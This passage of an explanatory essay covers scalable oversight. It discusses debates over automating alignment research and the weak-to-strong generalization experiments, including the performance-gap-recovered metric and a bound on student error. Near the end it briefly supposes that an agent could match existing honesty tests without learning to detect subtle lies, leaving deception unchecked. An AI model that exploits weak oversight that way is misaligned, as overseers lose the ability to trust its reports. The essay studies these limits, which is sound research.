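Joe Carlsmith was more hopeful about some of this work in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), arguing that much alignment research consists of ordinary experiments and that people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. Bowkis and colleagues attribute much of that record to repetition, since scientists have often misjudged ideas but later experiments corrected them. But a developer who wrongly concludes that a dangerous model is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

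The two views may apply to different parts of the same project. A reviewer can rerun an experiment and check the code, which supports Carlsmith's optimism about the result. It's harder to check whether the result will hold for a more capable model. The experts' labels in *TASTE* don't settle how well people judge such questions, because the labels measure agreement between researchers.

### Learning from questions people judge well

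A developer could instead train a model only on questions that people answer reliably, and hope it also does well on harder ones. Or the developer could train it on imperfect answers, and hope it learns the task and not the mistakes. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested the second approach in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the more capable AI system.

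They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do. Their measure of success was the share of the gap between the two that the weakly supervised model closed:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The student is the large model trained on the weak labels, and the ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied all its supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones, would recover none of it.

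Students usually did better than their supervisors. With a GPT-2-level supervisor and a training method that favored the student's own confident answers, GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Ordinary training recovered only about a tenth of the gap on the task closest to preference learning, where the model predicts which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

As with reward models, the kind of mistake matters. If a supervisor labels 80% of examples correctly and errs at random on the rest, a capable student may still score close to 100%. If the errors all follow a simple rule instead, a student that learns to predict the labels perfectly will score 80% and recover none of the gap.

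*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), by Moses Charikar and colleagues, makes the link between improvement and disagreement more precise for models that predict numbers. It shows that, under certain conditions, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the disagreement between the two, all measured as mean squared differences. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the student's predictions differ from its labels by 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. If the student reproduces every label, its error is the same as the supervisor's. One condition is that the student can represent the right answer, and a developer may not know whether it can.

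Burns and colleagues warned that large models may imitate people's mistakes more easily than a small model's. These models learn from human writing, so they may already represent what people tend to believe as well as what is true. Encouraging such a model to rely on its confident answers could help it overrule random errors, but it might also be confident about misconceptions it learned from people. In a comment on Irving's post, Roger Dearnaley similarly criticized research on weak supervisors for having barely begun to model the differences between kinds of human error. Fatigue, for example, may make errors more random, while manipulation pushes them in a particular direction.

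Bowkis and colleagues raise the same concern about training on easier tasks. A developer who wants an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The tasks seem similar, so skill at one might carry over to the other. But if the existing tests can't detect a subtle lie, an agent could predict their results perfectly without learning to detect one.

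The performance gap measure doesn't remove this difficulty, because computing it requires correct answers to the hard questions. Bowkis and colleagues therefore suggest testing these methods on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and on research problems that people solved after a model's training data ended. Success would be evidence that a model can improve on flawed supervision. The developer would still have to judge whether it will also do so on questions that experts get wrong.
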